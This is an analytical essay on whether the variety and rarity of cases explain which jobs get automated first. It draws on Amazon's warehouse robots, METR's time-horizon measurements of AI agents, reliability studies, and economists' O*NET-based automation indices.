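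Vulcan succeeds in 91% of its attempts in a building with millions of products and constantly changing stock. It recognises products from reference photographs but does not need to practise gripping each one. A new cereal box does not add a new type of case if the arm can treat it like any other box. *Demonstrating Multi-Suction Item Picking at Scale via Multi-Modal Learning of Pick Success* (2025), a paper from Amazon, tested one method on both loose products and packages for predicting which picks will succeed. The number of products in a catalogue is therefore a poor measure of the tail of rare cases. A better measure would count the combinations of shape, softness and position that need different handling.

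### Does variety explain the order?

The first few jobs fit the claim about rare cases. Robots started with moving shelves, which involves little variety. Years later they began sorting parcels, which vary more. Loose products vary most, and robots handle a much smaller share of that work. All these jobs need little training, so skill level cannot explain the difference.

The claim is less good at distinguishing between jobs that involve loose products. Sparrow picks from much the same catalogue as Vulcan, yet Amazon put Sparrow into regular use earlier. The difference is that Vulcan has to work in compartments with bands, lips and tightly packed products. One could count each arrangement of products as a further source of variety, and Park and colleagues mention the endless combinations that a compartment can hold. But, as with any test of the claim, a fair count would have to come from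 records of human pickers and stowers.

Many of the failures are also too common to be edge cases. Without its filter, Vulcan could not plan a pick for most requests. Stowing robots often encounter full compartments because Amazon fills them on purpose. In the tail model, rare cases make 99% reliability and above hard to reach, but these robots are still at or below 90%, so ordinary cases are at least part of what holds them back.

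That favours the explanation that touch and dexterity are hard in themselves. Amazon says that Robin and Sparrow rely on cameras and suction, and that Vulcan needed a sense of touch to work in crowded compartments. The Siemens robot's trouble with shaking a bag also supports this explanation, since shaking is a normal part of packing.

Yet dexterity cannot be the whole obstacle, because the stowing robot reached 92% of human speed using a hook, a plank and two conveyor belts instead of hands. It now trails people most on defects, and Hudson and colleagues write that expanding its use will require a disproportionate effort to reduce them. The robot damages products in only 0.24% of stows, but at that rate 14 billion stows a year would damage about 34 million products. Dexterity may explain why robots started this job late, but the last defects may be difficult to remove because of variety.

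It also matters how easily a robot can recover from a mistake. Robin succeeds in 93.7% of its picks and Vulcan in 90.9%, which is too small a gap to explain why Robin works on millions of parcels a day and Vulcan handled 12,000 orders in six months. Robin has had longer to spread, but its mistakes are also easier to recover from. Robin can usually try again, but when Vulcan cannot plan a pick, a mobile robot has to take the whole shelving unit to a human picker. Park and colleagues warn that this extra traffic could congest the floor.

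Cheap labour doesn't explain well why some of these jobs are automated before others, since they pay similar wages. Stowing is also a big enough job to be worth automating. At 243 products an hour, 14 billion stows take about 58 million hours, or roughly 29,000 full-time jobs. Low wages could still delay automation of all these jobs compared with better-paid work, because the machinery has to be cheap enough to compete. Vulcan's station, for example, has five robot arms in the space of one human picker's station.

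A planned change to Vulcan could help show whether its failures come mainly from limited dexterity or from the variety of products. The team has built a prototype blade for products that show only a narrow edge. It slides between products and grips them from the side by suction. Missed picks and requests with no safe grip made up roughly 830 of the 6,561 requests. If the blade fixed all of them, Vulcan would complete about 84% of its requests instead of 71.5%. A large gain across many kinds of product would suggest that the tool was the main limit, while a small gain, with the remaining failures spread over many causes, would suggest that rare cases were.

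## Do AI agents fail on the rare cases or on the long tasks?

Across different kinds of work, the length of a task is a poor guide to when machines will master it. A warehouse worker stows a product in about 15 seconds, yet Amazon's robot still fails at roughly one stow in seven. AI agents, which are AI models that work through a task in many steps using tools such as a web browser or a code editor, finish some software jobs that take a skilled person more than three working days. Within computer work, length could be a much better guide, because agents fail more often as tasks get longer. If length is what limits them, the variety of a task's rare cases may not help much in predicting when agents will take it over.

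### Measuring a time horizon

A model's time horizon is the length of task it can complete at a given success rate, usually 50%, where length is measured by how long the task takes a skilled human. Researchers at METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, introduced the measure in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025). They assembled 170 tasks, from multiple-choice questions that take a few seconds to software projects that take 30 hours. Skilled professionals attempted most of the tasks, and a task's length was the average time of those who succeeded. Each model then tried every task about eight times, and programs scored the attempts.

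For each model, the researchers fitted a curve that gives the probability of success on a task of length *t*:

P(success) = 1 / (1 + (*t*/*h*)ᵇ)

Here *h* is the time horizon, and *b* sets how steeply the probability of success falls as tasks get longer. When *t* equals *h*, the probability is one half.

The horizon grew from 2 seconds for GPT-2 in 2019 to 110 minutes for OpenAI's o3 in April 2025, doubling about every seven months. Progress has since sped up, and *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, November 2026) reported a doubling about every 3.6 months. Public models now reach horizons of up to 27 hours on METR's new, harder tasks with checkable answers.

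The trend is better established than any single horizon. When METR (2026) enlarged its set of tasks in January, it had measured human times for only 5 of the 31 tasks longer than eight hours and estimated the rest. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, a blogger's reanalysis of the data (ErnestScribbler, 2026), found that doubling times changed by less than 10% however it treated this uncertainty. The horizons themselves could be wrong by a factor of 2.3 in either direction.

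An agent with a 27-hour horizon would fail half the time on 27-hour jobs, so a company could not simply hand them over. In the 2025 data, horizons at 80% success were four to six times shorter than at 50%. If that ratio still holds, a 27-hour horizon would shrink to between 4.5 and 7 hours at 80%. Extrapolating the same curve to 99% would cut it to about 8 minutes. Nobody has measured a horizon at 99%, and METR warns that it currently has too few tasks to fit one, so the 8-minute figure only illustrates how much a demand for reliability might shorten the horizon.

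### Length, messiness and rarity

Benchmarks usually don't separate a task's length from its messiness and rarity. Finding a fault in a large program can take days and still be clean work, with a test at the end that either passes or fails. A customer's email asking for "the same as last time, only nicer" is short and messy, but it may be routine. An order for delivery on 29 February is rare, but it takes a minute to process and has one right answer.

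Length and rarity are easy to confuse because a long task gives rare cases more chances to turn up. If 1% of steps involve a case that the agent can't handle, a task of 10 steps has about a 10% chance of containing at least one, and a task of 100 steps has about a 63% chance. Success would then fall with length even if rare cases caused every failure. But success might also fall with length because agents lose track of what they are doing partway through long tasks, even when nothing unusual happens. A chart of success against length would look much the same in both cases.

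METR's choice of tasks doesn't help to separate the effect of rare cases from the effect of task length. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, the tasks are self-contained and well specified, and a program can judge the result. METR mostly creates tasks that models cannot do yet but might manage within a year or two. That is a sensible way to track progress, but it means the mix of common and rare situations in the tests may not resemble the mix in anyone's job.

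### What messiness does to the order

Kwa and colleagues tested messiness, which METR measures by counting features that make a test task more like real work. They scored their longer tasks on 16 such features, including novelty, limited resources and an environment that changed while the agent worked. The average task had only 3.2 of them. Agents did worse on the messier tasks than length alone predicted. The shortfall grew by 0.081 with each extra feature, and messiness accounted for about a quarter of the variation that length left unexplained (R² = 0.251).

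But progress was about as fast on the messier tasks as on the cleaner ones, which suggests that messiness delays a task's automation by a fixed interval. Suppose an agent's horizon on messy tasks is a quarter of its horizon on clean ones. With horizons doubling every 3.6 months, agents would become able to do a messy task about seven months after a clean task of the same length. They would become able to do a messy two-hour task at the same time as a clean eight-hour one. Messiness would then change the order of automation only slightly, and only among tasks of roughly similar length.

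A heavy tail of rare cases should behave differently, because the delay it causes grows with the reliability users demand. A trend in 50% success rates cannot show this delay.

The 2025 result also covers only mildly messy tasks, since the average task had few messy features and a program scored every task. In later research on messier work, METR found that agents performed substantially worse when it judged their work as a whole instead of relying on automatic tests.

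METR's November 2026 update added open-ended tasks that call for judgment. In one, models designed new AI evaluations, and METR's researchers considered none of them useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Faisal (2026), in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*, reports that METR rated Anthropic's Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar" at designing evaluations, whereas a year earlier every model had been clearly below it. Newsroom America attributes the lag on judgment tasks to how hard the answers are to check automatically, which competes with the rare-case explanation. METR has too few of these tasks to say how fast models are improving at them.

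Companies' own records suggest that agents do much worse on everyday work than on benchmarks. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) examines how far coding agents speed up the company's research. Udinmwen (2026), in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*, reports that agents completed 46% of research tasks that take people two to four hours. They succeeded at 79% of checks on training runs but failed 75% of complex coding tasks involving inference, the running of trained models. The research group Epoch AI tried six models on real tasks from its own work, and Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, found that none met the standard the group expects of an employee.

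*The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, by the investor Naam (2026), compares agents' horizons on work inside AI companies with horizons estimated from benchmark scores. At 80% success, the horizons on company work were about 16 minutes at OpenAI, after an adjustment, and 9 minutes at Google. The benchmark estimates were 33 and 41 times as long. Naam also calculates that the gap has widened since June. If so, agents are improving more slowly on real work than on clean tests, which contradicts METR's 2025 finding of equal rates of progress.

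Naam's comparison has weaknesses. Its benchmark horizons were converted from an index of general capability, not measured directly by METR. Some of the tasks staff set may have been impossible. Staff probably also hand over harder work as agents improve, which would hold down the measured horizon, much as Waymo's test drivers concentrate on whatever is still difficult. So the gap between benchmarks and everyday work is large, but its growth is uncertain. The comparison also doesn't show how much of the gap comes from rare cases, because everyday work at an AI company is messier than a benchmark in routine ways too.

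### Random slips or particular cases

Suppose an agent has the same small chance, *e*, of making a fatal error at every step. It then completes a task of *n* steps with probability (1 − *e*)ⁿ. If *e* is 1%, it completes 90% of 10-step tasks, 37% of 100-step tasks and almost no 1,000-step tasks. On this assumption, an agent's chance of success depends only on the task's length, and the way to automate longer tasks is to reduce the error rate per step.

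If an agent never makes careless mistakes but cannot handle certain cases, task length matters only because a longer task is more likely to contain one of those cases. More care would not help, because the agent has to learn how to handle them.

Running the same task several times helps to distinguish random slips from cases the agent cannot handle. Random slips happen in different places each time, so the agent should succeed on some attempts and fail on others. If the task contains a case the agent cannot handle, it will fail each time.

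METR ran this test on OpenAI's GPT-5, using tasks that take people between 90 minutes and 3 hours. GPT-5's 50% horizon was about 2 hours 17 minutes. *A Trust Layer for Agent Evaluation* (2026) describes a similar test, in which an agent using Anthropic's Claude Sonnet attempted 87 tasks five times each and succeeded in 19.3% of attempts. The table compares the results with what would happen if every attempt at every task had the same chance of success. For GPT-5, the calculation assumes six attempts per task, METR's usual number.

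| | Passed every time | Passed sometimes | Never passed |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | about 33% | about 33% | about 33% |
| Expected with a 50% chance on each attempt | 1.6% | 97% | 1.6% |
| Claude Sonnet | 14% | 14% | 72% |
| Expected with a 19.3% chance on each attempt | 0.03% | 66% | 34% |

Failures clearly cluster in particular tasks. Differences in length cannot explain this for GPT-5, because the longest of its tasks took people only twice as long as the shortest. If GPT-5 slipped at random, with more chances to slip on longer tasks, it would still have had mixed results on more than 90% of the tasks. The Sonnet result is weaker evidence, because its 87 tasks may differ more in length.

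Random slips are still common, though. Sonnet passed 24 tasks at least once but only 12 of them every time. Differences between tasks accounted for 78% of the variation in its scores, and differences between attempts at the same task for the other 22%. On 50 tasks that several agents repeated, the share with varying results ranged from 18% for one of OpenAI's models to 46% for Sonnet.

Some of the instability may come from the instructions. *On the Reliability of Computer Use Agents* (2026) traces unreliable results to randomness while the agent works, ambiguous task descriptions and changes in the agent's behaviour. When an instruction has two reasonable readings, an agent that guesses will succeed some of the time. In a table of repeated runs, this messiness in the task can look like carelessness by the agent.

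METR's success curve also falls too gradually with task length for random slips alone to explain it. If the chance of a slip were the same at every step, the 50% horizon would be 3.1 times as long as the 80% horizon (the ratio of ln 0.5 to ln 0.8). The measured ratio is four to six, as we would expect if tasks of the same length differed widely in difficulty. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, re-estimated the relationship between task length and difficulty for 26 AI systems on 228 tasks and found that difficulty barely changed between 2 and 30 minutes, although a 30-minute task allows 15 times as long to make a mistake.

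Task length matters more when the tasks span a wider range of lengths. In Kwa and colleagues' data, which covered tasks taking from seconds to many hours, length accounted for about 80% of the variation in average success. The relationship does not hold everywhere. METR notes that on SWE-Lancer, a benchmark of paid freelance software jobs, a job's price did not predict whether a model would succeed, though price ought to reflect the hours involved. Horizons also differ between kinds of work. They are 40 to 100 times shorter for tasks that require an agent to operate a computer by looking at the screen than for software tasks, partly because the models have poor vision.

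### Why a repeated failure need not be a rare case

An agent that fails a task every time may have met a rare case, or it may lack an ability that ordinary work requires, like the robot arm that could not grip products showing only a narrow edge. Benchmarks contain some repeated failures by design, because their developers look for tasks that agents can't quite do yet. Kwa and colleagues found that different models tend to succeed and fail on the same tasks, with an average correlation of 0.73, which fits both explanations.

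Transcripts of failed attempts also show general bad habits. Kwa and colleagues read 31 failed runs by GPT-4 and 32 by OpenAI's later model o1. GPT-4 kept repeating an action that did not work in 12 of its runs, compared with only 2 for o1. Half of o1's failures came from giving up too early. Habits like these can make a model fail a task that contains no rare cases, and a model that loses one of them improves on many tasks at once. This kind of improvement resembles the general learning that would make the number of types of rare case unimportant, and it is one reason horizons can grow so quickly.

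The agents that Kwa and colleagues studied were also getting better at recovering from errors, which the simple model of slips leaves out. A wrong command matters little if the agent notices the error message and tries something else, just as a warehouse robot can drop a parcel and pick again. Fatal slips are therefore likely where the agent gets no sign that it has gone wrong. The same researchers saw agents struggle most where they lacked clear feedback or had to find information they hadn't been given.

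Changing the input slightly comes closer to testing rare cases than repeating it does, because real customers seldom send the same request twice and a small difference may make a familiar case strange. Fail2Drive tested driving systems this way, using paired routes. For office agents, *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (2026) describes such changes as a fairly standard test, along with repeated runs, equivalent versions of the same input and checks on whether the agent obeys rules. It also recommends reporting how often errors happen and how severe they are.

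These measures can miss failures on rare cases, however. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (2026) counts an agent as consistent in its outcomes if it always succeeds or always fails at the same task, so an agent that mishandles a strange insurance claim the same way every time is perfectly consistent. Consistency scores help find slips, but someone also has to choose the strange claims to test.

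### Long tasks outside software

The best evidence on task length in other occupations comes from a survey of workers, *Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides* (Mertens, Kuzee and colleagues, 2026). The researchers took tasks from O*NET, the US Department of Labor's database of occupations and their tasks, and kept those in which a language model might save at least 10% of the time. They wrote examples of each task, more than 40 models produced answers, and people with experience of the job rated the answers from 1 to 9. A score of 7 or more meant that a manager would accept the answer without edits as at least minimally sufficient. The first version of the study, from spring 2026, covers more than 3,000 text-based tasks and more than 17,000 ratings.

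Success rates fell slowly as tasks got longer. From an average of 60%, the rate fell to about 52% for tasks that take people ten times as long. With a constant chance of failure at every step, it would have fallen to 0.6¹⁰, or 0.6%. In about three-quarters of the job families, length had no statistically detectable effect. In the others, a tenfold increase in length lowered success by 6 to 23 percentage points.

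The kind of work mattered more than the length of the task. Average success ranged from 47% for legal tasks to 73% for the text-based part of installation, maintenance and repair. That 26-point gap is more than three times the average effect of a tenfold difference in length.

The fall is much steeper in METR's tests, and Mertens and colleagues suggest that the steepness depends on how many steps rely on earlier ones. When debugging a program, each repair may expose another fault, so one mistake can ruin everything that follows, whereas a weak paragraph in a long market report does little harm to the next. The raters also applied a more forgiving standard than METR's automatic tests, and they judged a single written answer, so the models did not have to keep track of a long series of actions. Length is therefore likely to delay automation more for work in which errors build on one another,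 such as large software projects, than for work that merely takes a long time.

The study rules out one rival explanation but doesn't directly support the claim about rare cases, because its design excludes most of them. Mertens and colleagues wrote only two examples of each task and used only those that raters considered realistic and representative. A parcel claim in which a dog opened the box would probably have been excluded. The failures they counted, about 40% of answers on average, were mostly on ordinary work, as were many of the warehouse robots' failures.

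AI is improving quickly at ordinary work from this low base. A revised version from July, with more than 6,000 tasks and 60,000 ratings, reports that success on tasks of about an hour and a half rose from roughly 60% in the second quarter of 2024 to above 70% by the third quarter of 2025. In that version, Mertens and colleagues expect models to reach between 88% and 97% on most text-based tasks by 2030 if the trend continues. In the first version, the failure rate halved every 2.4 to 3.2 years. At that pace, each tenfold cut in failures, such as going from 90% to 99% success, would take 8 to 11 years, so a quick rise to 90% could still leave a long wait for 99.9%. These figures come from models released before the end of 2025, and newer ones may be improving faster.

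### A benchmark that samples by rarity

None of these benchmarks samples cases by how rare they are in real work. METR varies task length, Mertens and colleagues sample ordinary examples across occupations, and the reliability studies repeat or alter existing tasks. Waymo's collection does select rare road scenes, but it has no ordinary scenes for comparison. The evidence from agents therefore shows that failures cluster, but not whether they cluster in rare cases.

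Measuring a horizon at 99% success is hard partly because, according to METR, it would take about 300 highly diverse tasks for each range of task lengths. If the tasks were not diverse and realistic enough, the test could miss the kind that agents fail at in actual use. The figure of 300 matches the 3/*n* rule for proving that a system is reliable. The marking scheme could have wrong answers for far fewer than 1% of the tasks, or even a perfect agent would appear to fail.

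A better test could start from a company's log of cases that people handled before automation. Researchers would sort the cases into types by what the worker had to do differently, group the types by how common they are, and draw the same number of cases from each group. In the invented example below, rare types make up 2% of the logged cases.

| Type of case | Share of the log | In a random sample of 900 | In the test | Agent's failure rate | Share of all failures |
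|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Common | 90% | 810 | 300 | 0.5% | 24% |
| Occasional | 8% | 72 | 300 | 5% | 22% |
| Rare | 2% | 18 | 300 | 50% | 54% |

A random sample would contain about 18 rare cases, too few to measure their failure rate well, while the test would contain 300. Weighting each group's failure rate by its share of the log would then give the overall rate the company should expect in practice, here 1.85%. More than half of those failures would come from the rare cases, which make up 2% of the work.

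The three groups would need the same mix of human completion times and messiness scores, so that length or vague instructions could not explain a higher failure rate among rare cases. The agent would attempt each case several times, because a case it always fails needs a different remedy from one it sometimes fails. If the failure rate were the same in all three groups, rarity would not make the work harder for agents, and the number of types in the tail would be a bad predictor of when agents take the work over.

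With several such logs from different trades, researchers could test the order directly by comparing pairs of tasks of similar value. They could also check whether a case that is rare in one company's log is hard for a model that may have been trained on thousands of similar cases from the internet.

The main obstacle is probably access, because the logs belong to companies and contain customers' details. Sorting 10,000 cases by hand is also slow. Workers make mistakes, particularly on strange cases, so a second person would have to check the recorded answers. The test cases would have to stay secret, because cases a model has trained on are no longer rare for it.

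## Do economists' measures of tasks capture rare cases?

Economists have repeatedly rated how easily machines could do nearly every task in the American economy, using the O*NET database, which lists 18,796 tasks in 923 occupations. If any of these ratings measured how varied a task's cases are, researchers could use them to test the claim about rare cases instead of spending years sorting logs from one trade after another.

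An O*NET task is usually a single sentence about what workers normally do, such as "inspect motor vehicles", so it leaves out rare cases like a wasps' nest in the engine. The database does list some rare tasks, such as a judge's duty to perform weddings, but most weddings are ordinary cases of that task.

### Routine work and work with few exceptions

The oldest of these measures separates routine from non-routine work. In 2003 David Autor, Frank Levy and Richard Murnane called a task routine if people can do it "by following explicit rules", and non-routine if it takes problem-solving or complex communication. They argued that computers replace people in routine tasks and complement them in non-routine ones. According to Epoch AI's review of this literature up to 2023, these predictions matched the changes in demand for labour.

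Routine tasks tend to have few exceptions, because programmers can only write rules for cases they have thought of. The invented password desk would need six rules, one for ordinary requests and one for each of its five kinds of edge case, while the parcel desk would need 501. Amazon's engineers had this problem when the rules for their parcel-sorting arm became unmanageable.

Some tasks have few exceptions and still aren't routine. Hotel laundry workers fold thousands of nearly identical towels, yet none of them could write down how their fingers find the corners. Preparing tax returns is routine despite its many exceptions. A return can involve any of thousands of seldom-used provisions, but the law states each one as a rule, so programmers can cover many of them without waiting for an example of each.

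Machine learning widened the gap between being routine and having few rare cases. A system that learns from examples doesn't need explicit rules, and many tasks that economists had rated non-routine can now be automated. But such a system does need examples, and rare cases provide few. Routineness is therefore a better guide to what programmers could automate in 2003 than to what AI systems can learn now. A later version of the measure ranked drivers among the workers hardest to replace, and it did not predict that city taxis would lose their drivers before motorway trucks did.

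### Repetition, structure and frequency

That later version, which Autor and Daron Acemoglu published in 2011, uses ratings from O*NET's surveys. One rating measures how important it is to repeat the same physical or mental activities without stopping. Another measures how far a job is structured for the worker, rather than leaving the worker to decide on tasks, priorities and goals.

Neither rating measures how much cases vary. An emergency call handler repeats the same activity all day, but the callers' problems differ widely. The structure rating is about who makes the decisions. A call-centre worker with a strict script may hear something strange every hour, while a potter who chooses what to make may seldom be surprised.

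Both ratings also apply to whole occupations. To account for working conditions in *Who Counts as Exposed?*, Mouchel, Bouquet and Sheffi (2026) had to give every task in an occupation the same six occupational ratings. *Dull, Dirty, Dangerous?* (2026) also compares occupations when it sets O*NET's ratings of working conditions beside AI exposure scores. At that level, officiating weddings and sentencing criminals get the same rating for repetition when a judge does both.

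O*NET records how often workers do each task, on a seven-point scale from "yearly or less" to "hourly or more". In *Opening the Frey/Osborne Black Box*, Brandes and Wattenhofer (2016) set out to disprove the idea that frequent tasks are easier to automate because they produce more training data. They found almost no correlation between a task's frequency and its automation score. Those scores came from experts' forecasts, so the result shows only that the experts did not expect frequent tasks to be automated first.

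### Bottlenecks, suitability and time saved

Those forecasts came from Carl Benedikt Frey and Michael Osborne of the University of Oxford, who estimated in 2013 that 47% of American jobs were at high risk of automation. With the help of machine learning experts, they labelled 70 occupations as automatable or not. A statistical model then estimated the risk for the other 632 from their ratings on nine O*NET variables that represented bottlenecks for AI: finger dexterity, manual dexterity, cramped or awkward workplaces, originality, fine arts, social perceptiveness, negotiation, persuasion and caring for others.

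None of the nine is directly about rare cases. Originality comes closest, since an unfamiliar case may call for a new idea, but a designer can need originality every day for ordinary commissions. Brandes and Wattenhofer's attempt to divide the occupational scores among individual tasks shows how little the scores reflect exceptions. One of a judge's tasks in O*NET is to establish new rules where the law provides no procedure, which almost by definition means handling a rare case, yet their method gave that task a 100% probability of automation.

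"Suitability for machine learning", which Erik Brynjolfsson and Tom Mitchell proposed in 2017, captures rare cases somewhat better. Several of their conditions for suitability bear on rare cases: the task tolerates some errors, does not depend on wide background knowledge or common sense, and does not change quickly. Researchers later turned the idea into 23 questions for online raters, but they combined the answers into one overall score, so a task may score badly because its cases are unusual or because customers want to deal with a person.

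The most widely used measure today is the exposure score from *GPTs are GPTs* (2023), by Tyna Eloundou and three co-authors. A task scores 1 if a language model alone could halve the time it takes at the same quality, ½ if the model would also need additional software or the ability to interpret images, and 0 otherwise. Human raters and GPT-4 both assigned scores.

Rare cases hardly affect the test of whether AI halves the time a task takes. Suppose AI deals with the ordinary 95% of requests at both help desks, and people spend as long on an ordinary request as on a strange one. Human working time falls by 95% at both desks, so both pass, even though their rare requests are very different. Even a task in which 40% of cases were exceptions could pass.

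Mouchel and colleagues refined the method by having AI models divide each task into two to five subtasks and base the score on the one that dominates the working time. A minor step that AI can speed up therefore cannot decide the score, and neither can a rare case that takes up little time.

They also found that the count of highly exposed workers depends heavily on the half-point that Eloundou's scores give to tasks for which the AI needs additional software. The count is 5.5 million Americans if those tasks earn no credit and 74.1 million if they earn full credit. Some of the software that companies still have to build presumably handles exceptions, but the score cannot separate that work from connecting the AI to a company's database.

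### Schaal's four properties

Most exposure scores depend on what AI could do when researchers made them. Schaal (2025), in *A theory-based AI automation exposure index*, tried to avoid this by scoring tasks on four properties that should make them easy or hard for any AI. The properties come from the researcher Ege Erdil's explanation of Moravec's paradox, the observation that machines often struggle with what people find easy. Each property gets a score from 0 to 2, where 2 means easiest to automate.

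| Property | Example scoring 0 | Example scoring 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Performance variance between workers | Drawing blood | Developing trading strategies |
| Digital training data | Adjusting machinery by feel and sound | Debugging software |
| Tacit knowledge (2 means little needed) | Inspecting event facilities | Entering data from paper forms |
| The human brain's advantage (2 means small) | Repairing plumbing | Writing software documentation |

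Schaal had OpenAI's o4-mini, Anthropic's Claude 4 Sonnet and Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash score about 19,000 O*NET tasks. The averages weighted the three models equally and the four properties equally, and gave an occupation's core tasks double weight. Gemini returned usable scores for only about 60% of tasks, so Schaal kept occupations that at least two models had scored. That left 681 occupations to compare with older indices.

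Management, technical and scientific occupations scored highest for exposure, and maintenance, agriculture and construction scored lowest. Online merchants, logistics analysts and graphic designers were near the top, while riggers, power-line installers and quarry workers who split rock were near the bottom. Better-paid occupations tended to be more exposed.

The index has a correlation of 0.72 with Eloundou's scores, so each accounts for about half of the variation in the other. Schaal takes this as support for using AI models as raters, since the instructions to the models were quite different. The correlation is weaker evidence that the scores themselves are accurate. AI models produced both sets of scores from the same O*NET sentences, so both sets may contain the same misreadings. Gemini, for example, rated nearly all jobs with "technician" in the title as much more exposed than the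 other two models did.

"Performance variance" measures differences between workers, not between cases. The models were instructed to consider how much speed, accuracy or quality differs between workers with the same training and experience. Drawing blood scores 0 because trained staff do it about equally well, even though their patients range from babies to people with collapsed veins.

Using this property as a stand-in for rare cases could even reverse the prediction that tasks with many rare cases will be automated last. Workers who happen to have seen more rare cases will often do better than equally trained colleagues who have seen fewer. Many rare cases may therefore widen the gap between workers, which raises the task's score and makes it look easier to automate.

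Two of the other properties touch on rare cases. Schaal's definition of the brain's advantage includes common sense and learning from few examples, which people use when they meet something new, but the same score also covers touch, physical presence and social understanding. The score for training data reflects how many examples of a task exist, regardless of which cases they show, so a million ordinary parcel claims would get the top score even if the data included no unusual ones.

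Management may be a case where the index conflicts with the claim about rare cases. Staff often pass unusual problems up to their managers, so managers' work may contain many exceptions, yet the index puts management among the most exposed occupations. Maintenance is a less useful test because it combines varied conditions with physical work, which makes the effects of the two harder to separate.

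### Counting what a system must tell apart

The closest thing to a measure of case variety is in *Economics of Human and AI Collaboration* (Li, Aboutorabi and colleagues, 2026), from MIT's FutureTech group. The paper models how far it would pay firms to automate 420 tasks that depend partly on sight. For each task, GPT-4o estimated the number of separate visual decisions and the number of classes, or possible answers, for each decision. Five researchers checked the estimates. A driver inspecting a light truck makes about 20 decisions with two answers each ("working" or "not working"). A zoologist identifying an animal makes one decision, with hundreds of possible species.

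Li and colleagues then used entropy, a measure of uncertainty, to convert a vision system's accuracy into saved labour. If class *i* has probability *p*ᵢ, the entropy of a decision is

H = −(*p*₁ ln *p*₁ + *p*₂ ln *p*₂ + …)

With *n* equally likely classes this is simply ln *n*, or 0.69 for two classes and 6.2 for 500. People take longer to choose when entropy is higher, so the model assumes that working time is proportional to the uncertainty a worker has to remove. The share of visual work that a system saves is

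*r* = (H_task − H_AI) / (H_task − H_req)

where H_task is the uncertainty at the start, H_AI is what remains after the system has given its answer, and H_req is what remains when a person does the job to the usual standard. At *r* = 1 the visual work is fully automated.

Li and colleagues trained image-recognition models under 80 combinations of class count, data and model size to measure the resources that accuracy requires. Their fitted curves imply that a small training budget would save 80% of the work with two classes but only 35% with 500. With four times as many images, five times as much training and a model 20 times as large, the savings would be 91% with two classes and 75% with 500. More classes therefore delay full automation, but the extra resources narrow the gap from 45 percentage points to 16.

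The table compares airport security screeners with zoologists and wildlife biologists, assuming that the firms in an industry share one system.

| | Security screeners | Zoologists and wildlife biologists |
|---|---|---|
| Visual tasks | 8 | 2 |
| Classes per decision | 1 to 15 | 251 and 260 |
| Working time spent on these tasks | 24.4% | 13.2% |
| Working time that would pay to automate | 24.1% | 5.9% |
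| Part of that under full automation | 23.8% | 0% |

The direction fits the claim about rare cases, but it also fits a difference in skill level, because zoologists usually need a degree and screeners do not. The figures are also the model's estimates of what would be cost-effective, not records of what airports or wildlife agencies have done.

The zoologists' two tasks make a better comparison, since the same people do both. Automation would cover 72% of the time they spend classifying animals but only 12% of the time they spend counting populations, though both tasks involve about 250 classes. Counting populations takes ten separate kinds of decision, while classifying animals takes one. The number of classes is therefore a poor guide to how much of a task would be automated unless we also know the number of decisions.

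Scale matters even more than complexity in this model. Full automation would be worth its cost for only 2.4% of the wages spent on visual work if every firm built its own system, but for 95.8% if the whole economy shared one system per task. Savings on millions of workers' wages would then justify the cost of a system that can tell hundreds of classes apart.

A class is also different from a kind of case. One of the screeners' tasks is to watch for dangerous people whose pictures hang at the checkpoint. GPT-4o estimated that this task has one class, although every new picture shows a new face. "Suspicious bag" is also one class, although smugglers keep inventing new ways to hide things. A class count measures how many different responses a task needs, which matters because a driverless taxi can respond to many kinds of trouble with the same safe stop. But it doesn't measure how many different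 situations a system has to recognise to respond correctly.

The worked calculations also leave out rarity. They treat all classes as equally likely, so a species that a zoologist sees daily counts the same as one seen once in a career. The general formula for entropy uses frequencies, but it would still understate the difficulty that rare cases add, because entropy reflects the average effort of identifying the next case and rare cases add little to an average. With their actual frequencies, the password desk has an entropy of 0.28 and the parcel desk 0.51. By this measure the parcel desk is less than twice as complex, though it takes a hundred times as much experience to learn.

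### What the indices have predicted

None of these indices properly measures variety, so their successes and failures cannot directly confirm or refute the claim about rare cases. Their record does show how much is left for another predictor to explain.

The indices agree surprisingly little. Epoch AI compared the ones above with a measure by Edward Felten and co-authors, which links progress on AI benchmarks to the abilities that jobs require, and one by Michael Webb, which matches the wording of patents to job descriptions. Even the closest pair of AI-focused measures, Felten's and suitability for machine learning, shared only 8% of their variation.

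| Index | Compared with | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Routine work | Demand for labour in the computer age | Predictions matched the broad changes |
| Frey and Osborne; suitability for machine learning | Workers' reports of how automated their jobs are | Both went with increases, but added nothing beyond job features such as machine-paced work |
| Felten; Webb | Job advertisements | Exposed firms hired less for exposed roles |
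| Eloundou | Use of Claude, by occupation | Correlation of 0.64 |
| Eloundou | Use of Claude, among tasks with a score of ½ or 1 | Little better than chance |

The first three rows come from Epoch AI's review. The study of job advertisements, by Acemoglu and co-authors, also found the effect when it measured suitability for machine learning, but less reliably. Epoch AI notes that Eloundou's scores fit later case studies of AI in customer support, translation, programming and consulting. The scores were not much of a forecast, though, because the raters already knew what GPT-4 could do.

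The last two rows come from Mouchel and colleagues. The correlation of 0.64 is partly built in, because Anthropic's measure of Claude use counts a task as unused if Eloundou's score for it is 0. A fairer test looks only at tasks that the score rates as feasible. Among these, a task that people use Claude for has a higher score than one they don't about 54% of the time, counting ties as half, compared with 50% by chance. With scores from newer AI raters, the figure was 64% to 67%, so most of what determines use among feasible tasks is still unexplained. Rare cases may be part of it, but so may habit, cost, company rules and many people's use of other products.

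Using an AI model for a task is far from fully automating it. Nearly a quarter of the tasks that people had used Claude for count as unexposed in one version of Mouchel and colleagues' index. Most of these tasks include some drafting or documentation but are mainly about something else.

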